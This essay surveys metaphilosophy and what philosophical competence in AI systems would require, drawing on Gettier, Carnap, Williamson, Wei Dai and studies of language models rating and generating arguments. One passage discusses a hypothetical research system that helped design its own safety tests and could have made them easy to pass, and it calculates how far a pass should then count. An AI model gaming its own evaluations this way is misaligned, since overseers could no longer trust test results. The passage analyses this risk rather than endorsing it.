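# Metaphilosophy and philosophical competence in AI systems

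## What philosophical questions are, and what is being asked of a machine

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what it aims at and which methods it should use. For most of its history, metaphilosophers had to consider only human reasoners. Language models, AI systems that produce text, now write essays on free will and justice, so there is a practical need to say what would make such an essay good. Philosophical competence is the ability to make progress on philosophical questions, including by showing that a question is confused. It differs from fluency, which is the ability to produce text that reads like good philosophy, whether or not the reasoning is good.

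*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates them. Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises purely about what is. This argument is an apparent counterexample: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. There are two ways to deny that it is a real one. One is to object that the first premise already contains an "ought". The other is to object that the second premise is a moral claim, because granting that all her beliefs are true, for the purposes of this argument, means granting that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

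Both answers are short and clear, and they reach the same verdict. But the first answer is wrong. The word "ought" turns up in the first premise only inside a report of what somebody believes, and a person who thinks there are no moral obligations whatever could accept that report without discomfort. Three raters gave this answer full marks for clarity and an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1; the answer that picks out the second premise got between 0.95 and 1. (Even the better answer leaves something to argue about. "All her beliefs are true" carries no moral content if Aunt Dahlia's beliefs happen to concern only her cook.)

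Fluent philosophy has become easy to produce. Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), describes a world where AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning write one from a single instruction. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The estimate depends on the detection software and the false-alarm rate one accepts, and assistance may mean only polished English. Still, if journals are printing this text, an editor's impression that a paper reads well is a poorer guide than it used to be.

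*Argument Collapse* (2026) found some differences in form between essays by language models and human essays from New York Times debates. After a paragraph of rebuttal, the models moved directly to a proposal 36% of the time, compared with 18% for the human writers, who were about twice as likely as the models to continue the rebuttal in another paragraph. The essays were about public affairs, where readers often want a proposal, so the results support only a suspicion that models move on from difficulties too early in philosophy.

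### Questions that come without a method

Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher and historian of ideas, explained what makes a question philosophical in a 1962 newspaper article, extracted in UEFAP's *The Subject Matter of Philosophy*. Someone who asks where his coat is may not know the answer, but he knows to look on the chair and in the cupboard. Someone who asks for the cube root of 729 knows that a calculation will settle it. Berlin called the first kind of question empirical and the second formal, and observed that "What is a number?" is neither. Nothing in the question shows how to answer it, and there is no reference book or body of experts to consult with confidence.

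Berlin (1955), the minutes of a talk he gave in Cambridge, published in *Philosophy*, contains a better example. A child asks why he can't see Napoleon at the Battle of Lodi now. He would not be satisfied if someone collected Napoleon's remains from St Helena and put him back together, or if he were told that the past, by definition, isn't the present. Berlin thought that a child who goes on crying at this point is becoming a philosopher. He also concluded that once people settle on a technique for solving a puzzle, the puzzle stops being philosophical and becomes part of an empirical or a deductive science. If so, a machine that found a reliable method for answering a philosophical question would remove that question from philosophy, and "philosophical" describes the state of human methods at a given date as much as any special topic.

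Writers concerned with AI describe philosophy in terms close to Berlin's. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is the attempt to answer confusing questions that have no established methodology, and AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines it as "the study of confusing questions". Cooper and colleagues, who want AI to help people reason about such questions, give the most usable definition. They call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth (no independently known correct answer to check a proposal against) and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments.

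The second property rules out questions that are merely unanswerable. Nobody can check how many hairs Socrates had on his head the morning he died, but there is nothing to argue about either. The first property means only that nobody can look up the answer, not that there is no truth of the matter. Whether a fast procedure exists for splitting large numbers into primes is a mathematical question, since everyone agrees that a proof would settle it. Whether a certain compound causes cancer is an empirical question, which trials and population studies can decide. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question. Real problems often mix the kinds. In the theory of voting, it is a mathematical question whether a list of requirements for a fair voting rule is consistent, and a conceptual question whether the list captures what anyone means by fairness.

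### The Gettier case

The best-known specimen of progress by argument runs to three pages. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, attacked the following definition. Someone knows a proposition P exactly when three conditions hold together:

(i) the proposition is true;
(ii) the person believes it;
(iii) the person has a justification for this belief.

Gettier found similar versions of the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge in recent books by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer and, more tentatively, in Plato. Later writers claimed that philosophers had accepted this analysis for most of the history of philosophy, which is the kind of claim that a fluent summary repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls that claim a convenient fiction.

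In philosophy, an argument is a set of claims, called premises, offered in support of a conclusion. Gettier's argument has two premises about justification. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then he is justified in believing Q.

Gettier then tests the definition with a thought experiment, an imagined case. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without knowing it, has ten coins in his pocket. So his belief is true, and by the two premises it is justified. Yet it seems plain that he doesn't know it.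 In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true by coincidence.

The argument depends on the verdict that Smith doesn't know. That verdict is an intuition, a judgment about a case that seems true without being inferred from stated reasons. Gettier supports it by noting that the coins in Smith's own pocket make his belief true, while Smith relies on a count of the coins in Jones's. But someone could accept this and still insist that Smith knows. Philosophers mostly agreed with Gettier, though experimenters have since asked whether other people do.

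Philosophers immediately tried to repair the definition of knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* groups their attempts into families. One family adds a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on anything false. This handles both of Gettier's cases, since in each Smith reasons from a false belief about Jones. It works less well for a driver who looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, all the other barns are painted fronts. He infers nothing from a falsehood, yet many philosophers hesitate to say he knows that he is looking at a barn. Another family rules out beliefs that are true by luck. But a detective who happens to overhear a confession is also lucky, and she surely knows who did it. The condition must therefore specify which kind of luck prevents knowledge, which is very nearly the original problem. A stricter proposal requires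 justification that guarantees truth. Smith lacks such justification, but so does almost everyone about almost everything, so accepting the proposal would mean giving up most of what people ordinarily count as knowledge.

No repair has won general acceptance in six decades. Most epistemologists agree that the cases show something about knowledge but disagree about what. There has still been some progress, because since 1963 anyone defending the old definition has had to address Smith's case.

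### Training without an answer key

A language model starts out as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in a vast body of text, and after every prediction they adjust the numbers to make the word that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue any sort of text, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the text it learned from presumably contains bad philosophy as well as good. In further training, people or a second model score the model's answers, and the developers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do the scoring by comparing the result with a known answer or running tests on the code. A model can then attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed,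 however strange they look. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made their rapid gains on tasks of this kind.

In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found them so badly written that nobody could read them without an AI's help, though she added that there was a lot to learn from them. The manuscripts showed competence with hardly any fluency, which is acceptable in mathematics because a proof doesn't need to read well for someone to check it.

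Philosophy, by contrast, has problems such as Gettier's, for which there is no set of correct answers to score against. Somebody has to judge each attempt, and if the judges like confident, well-organized prose, training will produce it. Cooper and colleagues also conjecture that training a model to please its users may impair its judgment, and that safety training may make it less likely to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do.

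Software can check whether a philosophical argument's conclusion follows from its premises. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, to check arguments once they are in formal notation. Lean could confirm that Smith's belief about the coins follows from his belief about Jones. It would also pass the argument about Aunt Dahlia, which is valid, as both critics said. But it could not determine whether the second premise of that argument is a disguised moral claim, or whether Smith's belief about the coins is knowledge. Pensatura also records how each argument's premises are supposed to support its conclusion and lets objections be attached to that record, but someone or something still has to judge whether the objections are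 any good.

### Answering, dissolving, and refusing the question

A machine that was good at philosophy would be able to dissolve questions as well as answer them. Answering the Gettier problem means stating a condition for knowledge that handles the cases of Smith, the driver and the detective and survives the next counterexample. Dissolving it means showing that the puzzlement comes from a mistake. Someone might argue, for instance, that the search for a condition assumes that the word "knows" has a strict definition, as "bachelor" perhaps does, and that most words have none. On this view, once we have described Smith's evidence, his luck and the contents of both pockets, there is nothing left to find out. Whether this dissolution succeeds is disputed. Anyone who proposes it has to argue for it, as for any other claim, rather than just say "it all depends what you mean by knowledge".

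Some questions are ill-posed and have no correct direct answer as they stand. For example, no date correctly answers "When did Smith learn that Jones would get the job?", because Jones doesn't get the job and nobody can learn what is false. A competent response names the faulty presupposition and, if possible, supplies the question the speaker should have asked, such as "When did Smith come to believe that Jones would get the job?" Other questions are ill-posed because a term lacks a definition or because the answer depends on something the speaker left out. Recognizing an ill-posed question is a different skill from dissolving a problem, because a dissolution typically comes at the end of a long inquiry, whereas an ill-posed question calls for suspicion before the inquiry starts. A fluent model can sound competent without this skill, since it can use the same assured tone to give a date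 for Smith's discovery or to dismiss a sound question as confused.

### A three-year study of philosophers

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), a study based on interviews with philosophers, concluded that models were too servile, passive and incurious to help philosophers as much as a colleague or a good book does. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students, including nine students and four professors, who were recruited through social media in 2023. Each year the researchers interviewed the participants, who proposed questions that they thought would best tell a human from a machine. Eleven professors outside the group each answered one question. The researchers also put every question to a language model, using GPT-3.5 in the first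 year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third. The participants then rated the answers on a five-point scale, using criteria they had drawn up together, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Year | Mean rating, AI answers | Mean rating, professors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model led on every criterion, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). In the interviews, however, participants began by resisting the technology, came to accept it as a tool, and ended by denying on principle that it could think philosophically. As they came to credit it with formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries they drew around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking" (final version, quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*). One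 participant said in 2025 that real depth lies in questioning the premises of a question, and that AI never does this. Yet the group had rated the model higher on depth, using criteria that reserved the top mark for answers that engage deeply with the tradition or challenge the foundations of the question.

Weinberg offers an uncharitable reading, that the philosophers were changing their standards after the fact. Weinberg also gives the researchers' more charitable one, that the encounter made the philosophers articulate what they had always valued in philosophy. The ratings may also have mostly measured fluency. Hiding the author's name does not hide the style, and Cooper and colleagues found in their own work that raters could often recognize machine-written criticism at sight.

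The numbers are not very reliable in any case. The group lost two members in 2024 and two more in 2025, and the 2025 paper gives averages without a completed statistical analysis. Every participant received 40 yuan a year, which gave the professors little incentive to write their best answers. The professors' average also rose by nearly half a point, though the same eleven people were writing, so either the questions got easier for them or the marking became more lenient. Some of the machine's rise may have the same cause, but that would not explain how it overtook the professors. The study is decent evidence that, in one small group, people's blind ratings didn't match their stated convictions. It can't establish what philosophers in general believe, and it is a poor guide to present systems, which are well beyond GPT-4.5. It also can't settle whether the participants were right about the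 machine, because the only people who judged the highly rated answers were the participants themselves, whose judgment was in question. A harder test would have included a few questions like the one about when Smith learned that Jones would get the job, and counted how often the model and the professors supplied a date.

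## Accounts of philosophical method and what each would have a machine do

A machine that passed such a test would still need a method for working on the well-posed questions. Philosophers have described their own method in several incompatible ways, and each description would have a machine do something different.

### Conceptual analysis

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to say what it takes for a concept to apply. Traditionally, the result is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, met by every instance of the concept and by nothing else. The three conditions that Gettier attacked were a proposal of this kind.

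Frank Jackson, who did much to revive conceptual analysis, thinks metaphysics cannot do without it. According to *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a handout from a Harvard seminar, he calls a metaphysics serious if it aims at a complete account of its subject in terms of a limited number of basic notions. An example is physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. A physicalist who believes in free will has to explain how it fits into a physical account, since the word "freely" does not occur in physics. *Red, Bitter, Best*, Yablo's review of Jackson's book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, sets out how Jackson would have her proceed. She collects people's verdicts on possible cases, such as whether a hypnotized man or a man with a gun at his back acts freely, and looks for the hypothesis that makes best sense of them. This gives her the ordinary theory of freedom, which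 assigns freedom a role. Then she asks whether anything in the physical account plays that role. If nothing does, she can deny that anyone is free, or she can adjust the concept a little and admit it.

Jackson applies the method to colour, starting from the platitude that yellowness is the property objects present to us when they look yellow. Presenting a property involves causing an experience, and only physical properties of objects cause them to look yellow, so yellowness is a complex of physical properties. Yablo replies that the same platitude holds for bitterness, with tasting in place of looking, yet a bitter chemical would stop being bitter if people's typical experience of it changed. Colour, on Jackson's account, doesn't depend on us in that way, so the platitude alone can't settle what sort of property it describes.

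The method's least disputed success is Gettier's, and it is a refutation. Sixty years of failed repairs suggest that the search for conditions is hopeless, at least for concepts people care about. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that analysis never needed an explicit definition. Describe the case of the Ford and Barcelona without using the word "know", and anyone who has the concept of knowledge can tell by reflection that Smith lacks it. Analysis, on their account, consists in going through such cases and noting which features make a difference. It may yield longer and longer expressions that fit the concept better and better without ever fitting exactly. (Jackson is a little more hopeful than Chalmers that a satisfactory finite definition exists.)

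Chalmers and Jackson also make the wider claim that a sufficiently full description of the world in basic terms would allow someone to work out ordinary truths, such as where the water is. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects that this person would need principles connecting the two kinds of description, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for those principles without making their claim trivial. An engineer may be less troubled by this than a philosopher, because a language model gets from descriptions to verdicts without anyone having written the principles down. The engineer needs to check whether the verdicts are right.

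On the traditional version, a machine would take a word and some verdicts about cases and produce a definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models try this for 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving. Each run began with a short definition written by a philosopher. A model produced a counterexample, another copy or another model repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. One counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun" was that a stressed professional may be playing poker without enjoying it, though poker is still a game. All five human raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted this. But they accepted an average of only 32% of 60 counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the same model, acting as judge, accepted 60%. For example, it classified children's make-believe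 without rules as a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, while four of the five humans said it isn't one.

In the longest runs, which mixed three models over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its rated accuracy rose for two rounds and then stayed flat, because the repairs tended to add exceptions to a list. So the longer definitions did not achieve the better fit that Chalmers and Jackson hoped for. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. That drop could mean the definitions improved, since a perfect definition has no counterexamples and the prompt asked for one regardless. The flat accuracy ratings count against this, though they also came from Opus 4.5. Nobody has had human philosophers play the same number of rounds, and stronger models have appeared since.

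Yablo finds a circularity in Jackson's treatment of ethics that better counterexamples would not remove. Jackson identifies rightness with whatever plays the rightness role in mature folk morality, the morality people would arrive at after debate and critical reflection. But morality might develop badly, through self-interest or slanted analogies, so he must mean the morality people would reach by developing the present one *reasonably*. By the same method, reasonableness is whatever plays the reasonableness role in our theory of reasons, once people have developed that theory in the most reasonable way. A machine instructed to extrapolate human morality in Jackson's way would therefore already need a standard for which developments are reasonable.

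### Explication and conceptual engineering

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, was much more interested in replacing defective concepts than in describing them. He called this explication, the transformation of "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the work into analyzing the meaning a term already has and stipulating a new one. The analysis can be brief. Alfred Tarski, the logician who explicated truth, only needed to make clear that he meant "true" as in "true sentence," not as in "true friend."

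The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives four criteria by which Carnap judged a replacement:

- exactness: the new concept should belong, where possible, to a clear and precise framework;
- similarity: it should preserve the intended uses of the old one, though it need not apply to exactly the same things;
- fruitfulness: it should help people to state laws, or connect with theories that already work;
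- simplicity: once the other criteria are satisfied, the simplest candidate wins.

All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Biologists gave up some similarity for fruitfulness when they stopped counting whales as fish.

Carnap's own best example is confirmation, the relation between evidence and a hypothesis it supports. The philosopher Carl Hempel had pointed out in 1945 that two seemingly obvious principles about confirmation together imply that anything confirms anything. The first is that an observation confirms any hypothesis that implies it. The second is that whatever confirms a claim also confirms anything that follows from the claim. Suppose Smith counts ten coins in Jones's pocket. The hypothesis "Jones has ten coins in his pocket and the moon is cheese" implies this observation, so the count confirms the hypothesis. That the moon is cheese follows from the hypothesis,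 so the count confirms that too.

Carnap's remedy was to separate two concepts. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for its probability given evidence E. Then

E confirms H *absolutely* when P(H | E) > t, for some fixed threshold t;

E confirms H *incrementally* when P(H | E) > P(H).

The principle about observations is true of incremental confirmation, because a hypothesis becomes more probable when something it implies turns out to be true, provided that the hypothesis had some chance of being true and the observation wasn't already certain. The principle about consequences is true of absolute confirmation, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. Neither concept satisfies both principles, so the argument about the moon fails.

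Peter Strawson, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected that replacing a concept in this way does not solve the philosophical problem but "change[s] the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. He held that if a problem disappears when someone states it precisely, it was a fake problem. This answer is convincing for confirmation, where one word was used for two concepts, but less so for the Smith case. One could stipulate that "knowledge" means justified true belief, a definition that is simple, fairly exact and close to ordinary use. It would follow that Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but hardly anyone who was puzzled by the case would feel helped. To defend replacing a particular concept, Carnap's reply therefore has to show which confusion in the old word produced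 the puzzle.

Philosophers now often discuss all this under the name "conceptual engineering", which also covers redesigning concepts for practical or political ends. Brun (2015) classes explication as the part of it that re-engineers concepts for theoretical purposes.

A machine that explicated would take in a word, its relevant uses and a purpose, and produce several candidate replacements with an account of what each gains and gives up. Software could test similarity against a list of agreed cases, and a formal language would provide much of the exactness. Fruitfulness can be judged only later, when people try to build something with the new concept. The machine's developers would also have no correct output to train toward, since for Carnap there is no correct explication, just as there is no correct language. Someone would also have to choose the purpose, because the everyday category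 "fish" serves a trawlerman well even if a zoologist needs a different one.

### Choosing theories by their virtues

Philosophers can also choose between theories much as scientists do, an approach that suits Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is itself a science. They look for the theory that best explains the data, which may include intuitions about cases, common sense and the results of other fields. They compare rival theories for fit with the data, simplicity, scope and agreement with what people already know, and accept the best one until a better one comes along. In conceptual analysis a single clear case can be enough to reject a definition, but on this approach a philosopher may keep a simple and powerful theory despite a conflicting case, just as a physicist may attribute a stray reading to a faulty instrument. A defender of the old definition of knowledge could dismiss the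 verdict on Smith in this way.

Appealing to the virtues succeeds against the hypothesis that the universe is five minutes old and came into being complete with fossils, photographs and memories. No observation can refute this hypothesis. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, lists its falsity among the things that people know without being able to verify them. The virtues explain how people know it, since an old universe accounts for the fossils and the memories together, while the five-minute hypothesis has to posit each separately. The success is modest, because hardly anyone doubted that the hypothesis was false.

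It is unclear why a simpler philosophical theory should be more likely to be true. Physicists can trust a simple law because it predicts new measurements, but ethicists have no measurements to test a theory against. Bentham's Bulldog reports a reply from Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term prospects of AI. Shulman suggests that developers train several superintelligent systems on different "epistemic constitutions", sets of rules about how far to trust intuitions, how to rank the theoretical virtues and how to trade simplicity against fit. The developers would find which constitution does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the system trained on it the philosophical questions.

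Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail, because success in the checkable fields may depend mostly on having simple theories, whereas getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Developers could test part of this worry before anyone builds a superintelligence by giving current models different constitutions and seeing whether the ranking of virtues that works best in mathematics also works best in forecasting. If the ranking didn't carry over even between two checkable fields, there would be little reason to trust it in ethics.

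A machine of this kind would take in weighted data, a set of rival theories and a ranking of the virtues, and output the theories in order of merit. That order depends heavily on the weights. The old definition of knowledge loses if the verdict about Smith has a heavy weight, but may win on simplicity if the weight is light.

### A process that never announces its result

These accounts all assume that philosophers already have a method. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, starts from the premise that they don't. In his 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he suggests that philosophy may be a general-purpose but painfully slow way of solving problems. That would explain why people have done best when they used it to find faster methods, such as science, instead of settling questions about nature one at a time by philosophical argument.

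His most original comparison is with a variant of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An ordinary machine solves a problem by printing the answer and halting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that may go back and edit what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the final text is correct, even if it never halts. Imagine such a machine checking a definition against every possible case. It prints "no counterexample" and starts searching, and if it ever finds a counterexample it changes the text. Sooner or later the printout is right and stays right. But someone who reads "no counterexample" cannot tell whether the search has been fruitless because the definition is correct or because the machine hasn't got to the awkward case yet. Readers of Ayer in 1962 were in this position. Dai thinks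 philosophy may be like this throughout, with people revising their views in response to an endless stream of arguments and never receiving a signal that they have finished. (It could also be worse, since nothing guarantees that the revisions in philosophy ever stop.)

Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

A. proposing new ideas, arguments and objections;

B. evaluating the existing ones;

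C. updating, in the light of past arguments, a hidden state that changes how one does A and B.

After Gettier, for example, one philosopher proposed that knowledge must not rest on a falsehood, and another judged that the case of the driver among fake barns refutes this. People who spent years on such cases presumably also came to notice luck they would once have missed. The journals contain the proposals and verdicts, but not this change in the philosophers.

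Developers could teach a machine only to evaluate arguments. They would collect human ratings, train a model to predict them, and have a program search through millions of arguments for the highest scorers. Dai thinks this might turn out well, but he sees no way to be confident that it would. The search may find adversarial examples, which are arguments that score well because they exploit an error in the learned evaluator. The evaluator's standards would also be fixed when training stopped, whereas human standards change in response to new arguments, so a model trained on ratings from 1962 would still apply that year's standards. And since nobody can observe the hidden state or knows how it works, nobody could check that the machine would reach the conclusions human philosophers would have reached.

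Dai thought in 2019 that the proposing of ideas would be very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning, because there were so few examples to learn from. Later results in mathematics count against this. Reasoning models learn by trial and error as well as by imitation, and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts contain many proposals that no human had made. There is less evidence in philosophy. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, quotes a Professor Greco, who gave a model a question combining two ideas that philosophers rarely discuss together, so that it couldn't just summarize its training data. He found that it had reasoned its way to a novel answer, and he compared the work with that of his graduate students. The blog's editor inserted a "sic" after "reason", on the ground that models only mimic reasoning, but good mimicry would be enough for Dai's part A. Goldstein's *Philosophy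 Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* describes a more mixed case. The model Claude wrote most of an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published, but Goldstein had supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors.

Dai's worry about evaluation looks sound. Opus 4.5 agreed with individual human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Drucker and Mahowald measured between 0.23 and 0.46 for the model with each human, and between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of humans. That makes the model a tolerable judge of single counterexamples. But in 96 of the 108 disagreements over validity, it accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. A program that searched for whatever this judge would accept would soon accumulate the model's mistakes.

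Their study also bears on the hidden state. In half of the runs, the models saw the full record of earlier counterexamples and repairs. They evidently did not learn from it, since 35% of Opus's counterexamples were valid with the record and 36% without it. Ten rounds is not much to learn from, though, and newer models may make better use of them.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about evaluation because people can generally recognize better philosophy than they can produce. For example, readers can see how good the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit is without being able to write like him. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems until the systems were somewhat better than their graders, and the improved systems could then grade the next generation, and so on. The premise is plausible for one step, but over many steps the result depends on which way the graders err, because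 systems that learn from a lenient grader are likely to be lenient in the same places.

One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* rejected Dai's starting point, arguing that philosophers are bad at answering questions but good at asking them, and that their job is to cut a manageable piece from a big question and pass it to a science that can deal with it. Another replied that philosophers propose answers all the time and fail only to convince each other. If Berlin was right that a question leaves philosophy once people agree on a technique for answering it, philosophy's record looks poor partly because other fields get the credit for its successes. Still, Gettier answered the question in his title ("no"), and no other field was needed. The first commenter's objection suggests that, besides answers, a machine could usefully produce questions precise enough for another field to take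 up, and success at that would be much easier to check.

### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have gone further than most in turning philosophical method into explicit machine steps. Their earlier paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argued that AI tools that assist human philosophers could change philosophy as much as writing did. Pensatura, the prototype that Clay described in November 2026, is supposed to do the core philosophical work itself. It has AI investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer, and it keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them or challenge them. When it interprets an author, it also stores rival readings, and it keeps improvements to an argument separate from what the author argued. It already processes about two billion tokens (fragments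 of words) a day.

For now, Pensatura handles philosophical questions about AI research. One of Clay's examples is how much authority an AI laboratory should give to a research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. An argument in the record might have two premises, that the system helped design the tests and that a system in that position could have made them easy for itself. The conclusion would be that a pass should count for less than usual. Pensatura also requires a separate claim about how the premises support the conclusion, perhaps that they make it probable without guaranteeing it. This claim can have its own grounds and objections, so a critic can accept both premises and still dispute how well they support the conclusion. Lean can check any step that is meant to be strictly deductive.

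Lean cannot settle how much less a pass should count, but Pensatura can also assess probabilities. Suppose the laboratory thinks the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and that a safe system would pass 95% of the time. If an unsafe system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of safety to about 90%. If an unsafe system that had helped to write the tests would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 54%. In Carnap's terms, the pass confirms safety incrementally in both cases, but with a threshold of 0.9 it confirms safety absolutely only in the first. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends almost entirely on whether an unsafe system's pass rate is nearer to 10% or 80%.

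Somebody, human or machine, has to judge that figure, and also whether the formal version of a premise means what the English one did, whether the premises are true, and whether the record leaves out an important objection. Someone must also decide when to stop. Clay wants answers "quickly enough to inform consequential decisions", but the record remains open to challenge indefinitely. Pensatura is thus somewhat like Dai's machine with a deadline, when the laboratory acts on whatever answer is on the tape. Justin Weinberg, who published Clay's post, doubts the project's underlying conception of philosophy as a supply of answers. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out when such a system's philosophy would count as a success.

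## Whether philosophical skill is ordinary reasoning or a separate ability

Pensatura relies on a proof checker, probabilities and a record of sources, all of which other fields use too. That design is sensible if philosophers reason much as everyone else does. But if philosophy requires a separate ability, a machine might master every science and still be bad at philosophy. Exceptionalism about philosophy is the view that philosophy differs from every science, in method or subject, more than the sciences differ from one another. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, has argued against this view for two decades.

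### Philosophy as one more science

In *Philosophy and Common Sense 3* (Williamson and Sunday-Grève, 2022), Williamson counts any "systematic, critical, evidence-based inquiry" as science. By this standard philosophy is a science, as are mathematics and history, though neither of those relies on experiments. He concedes in Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson* that this claim is not very demanding. His more specific claims about what philosophers seek, what they study and how they work are the ones that matter for machines.

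Williamson holds that philosophers seek knowledge. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein say that they should seek understanding instead. Williamson replies that understanding is a kind of knowledge, because anyone who doesn't know why something happened doesn't understand why it happened. He also distrusts attempts to dissolve philosophical questions, because he finds that the proposed "clarifications" usually rest on dogmatic assumptions about meaning. This is a fair warning to anyone who would dissolve the Gettier problem with a theory about which words have strict definitions. But it may still be possible to dissolve some questions, and Carnap seems to have done so by separating two kinds of confirmation.

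Williamson also holds that philosophers study the world and not just words or concepts. One objection starts from a widespread theory on which the content of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. A truth that could not have been false is true in all of them. So if philosophical truths are of this kind, they all have the same content as "0 = 0", and it seems that philosophers can only be learning about language. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, answers with the example of a square floor. Someone who counts 17 tiles along each side knows that there are 17² tiles on the floor, but if she is bad at multiplication, she may not know that there are 289. The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations, yet she learns something about the floor when she gets from one to the other. The puzzle therefore arises for everyday statements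 as well, and whatever explains her progress can explain a philosopher's.

Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, points out that even mathematicians do more than deduce, since their proofs start from first principles that they cannot prove. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people believe these principles because they can see that the consequences are true. Philosophers who choose theories by their virtues reason in the same way. Philosophers also build models, as biologists do. To explain why so many species have two sexes and not three, a biologist can write down rules for reproduction with three and calculate what would go wrong. Nobody expects such a model to be realistic. Epistemologists have built mathematical models of what people know about one another's knowledge, and computer scientists and economists now use them. On this view, philosophers' failure to find an exceptionless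 definition of knowledge is no more embarrassing than biologists' failure to find exceptionless laws about living things.

In *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019), a reply in the same journal, the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett mostly agreed with Williamson but warned that metaphysicians who put their shared intuitions into axioms may mistake the result for the real nature of time. He compared this to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes's attempt to put ordinary people's beliefs about liquids into axioms. Hayes, however, knew that these beliefs were partly false (they imply that siphons are impossible). Dennett's remedy is a thorough knowledge of the other sciences, which an AI system trained on all of them ought to have.

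### Thought experiments without a special faculty

Williamson once held something close to the view that verdicts such as "Smith doesn't know who will get the job" come from a kind of insight that other sciences don't use. For a workshop in 2002, he treated intuition as a distinct mental state, comparable to seeing. When he wrote up the talk, he looked for simple examples from outside philosophy and couldn't find any. Each candidate turned out to be a complicated conditional. For example, a reader who judges "I am obliged to jump into the pond and save the child" knows that she would be obliged to jump if she were beside the pond, since she isn't actually there.

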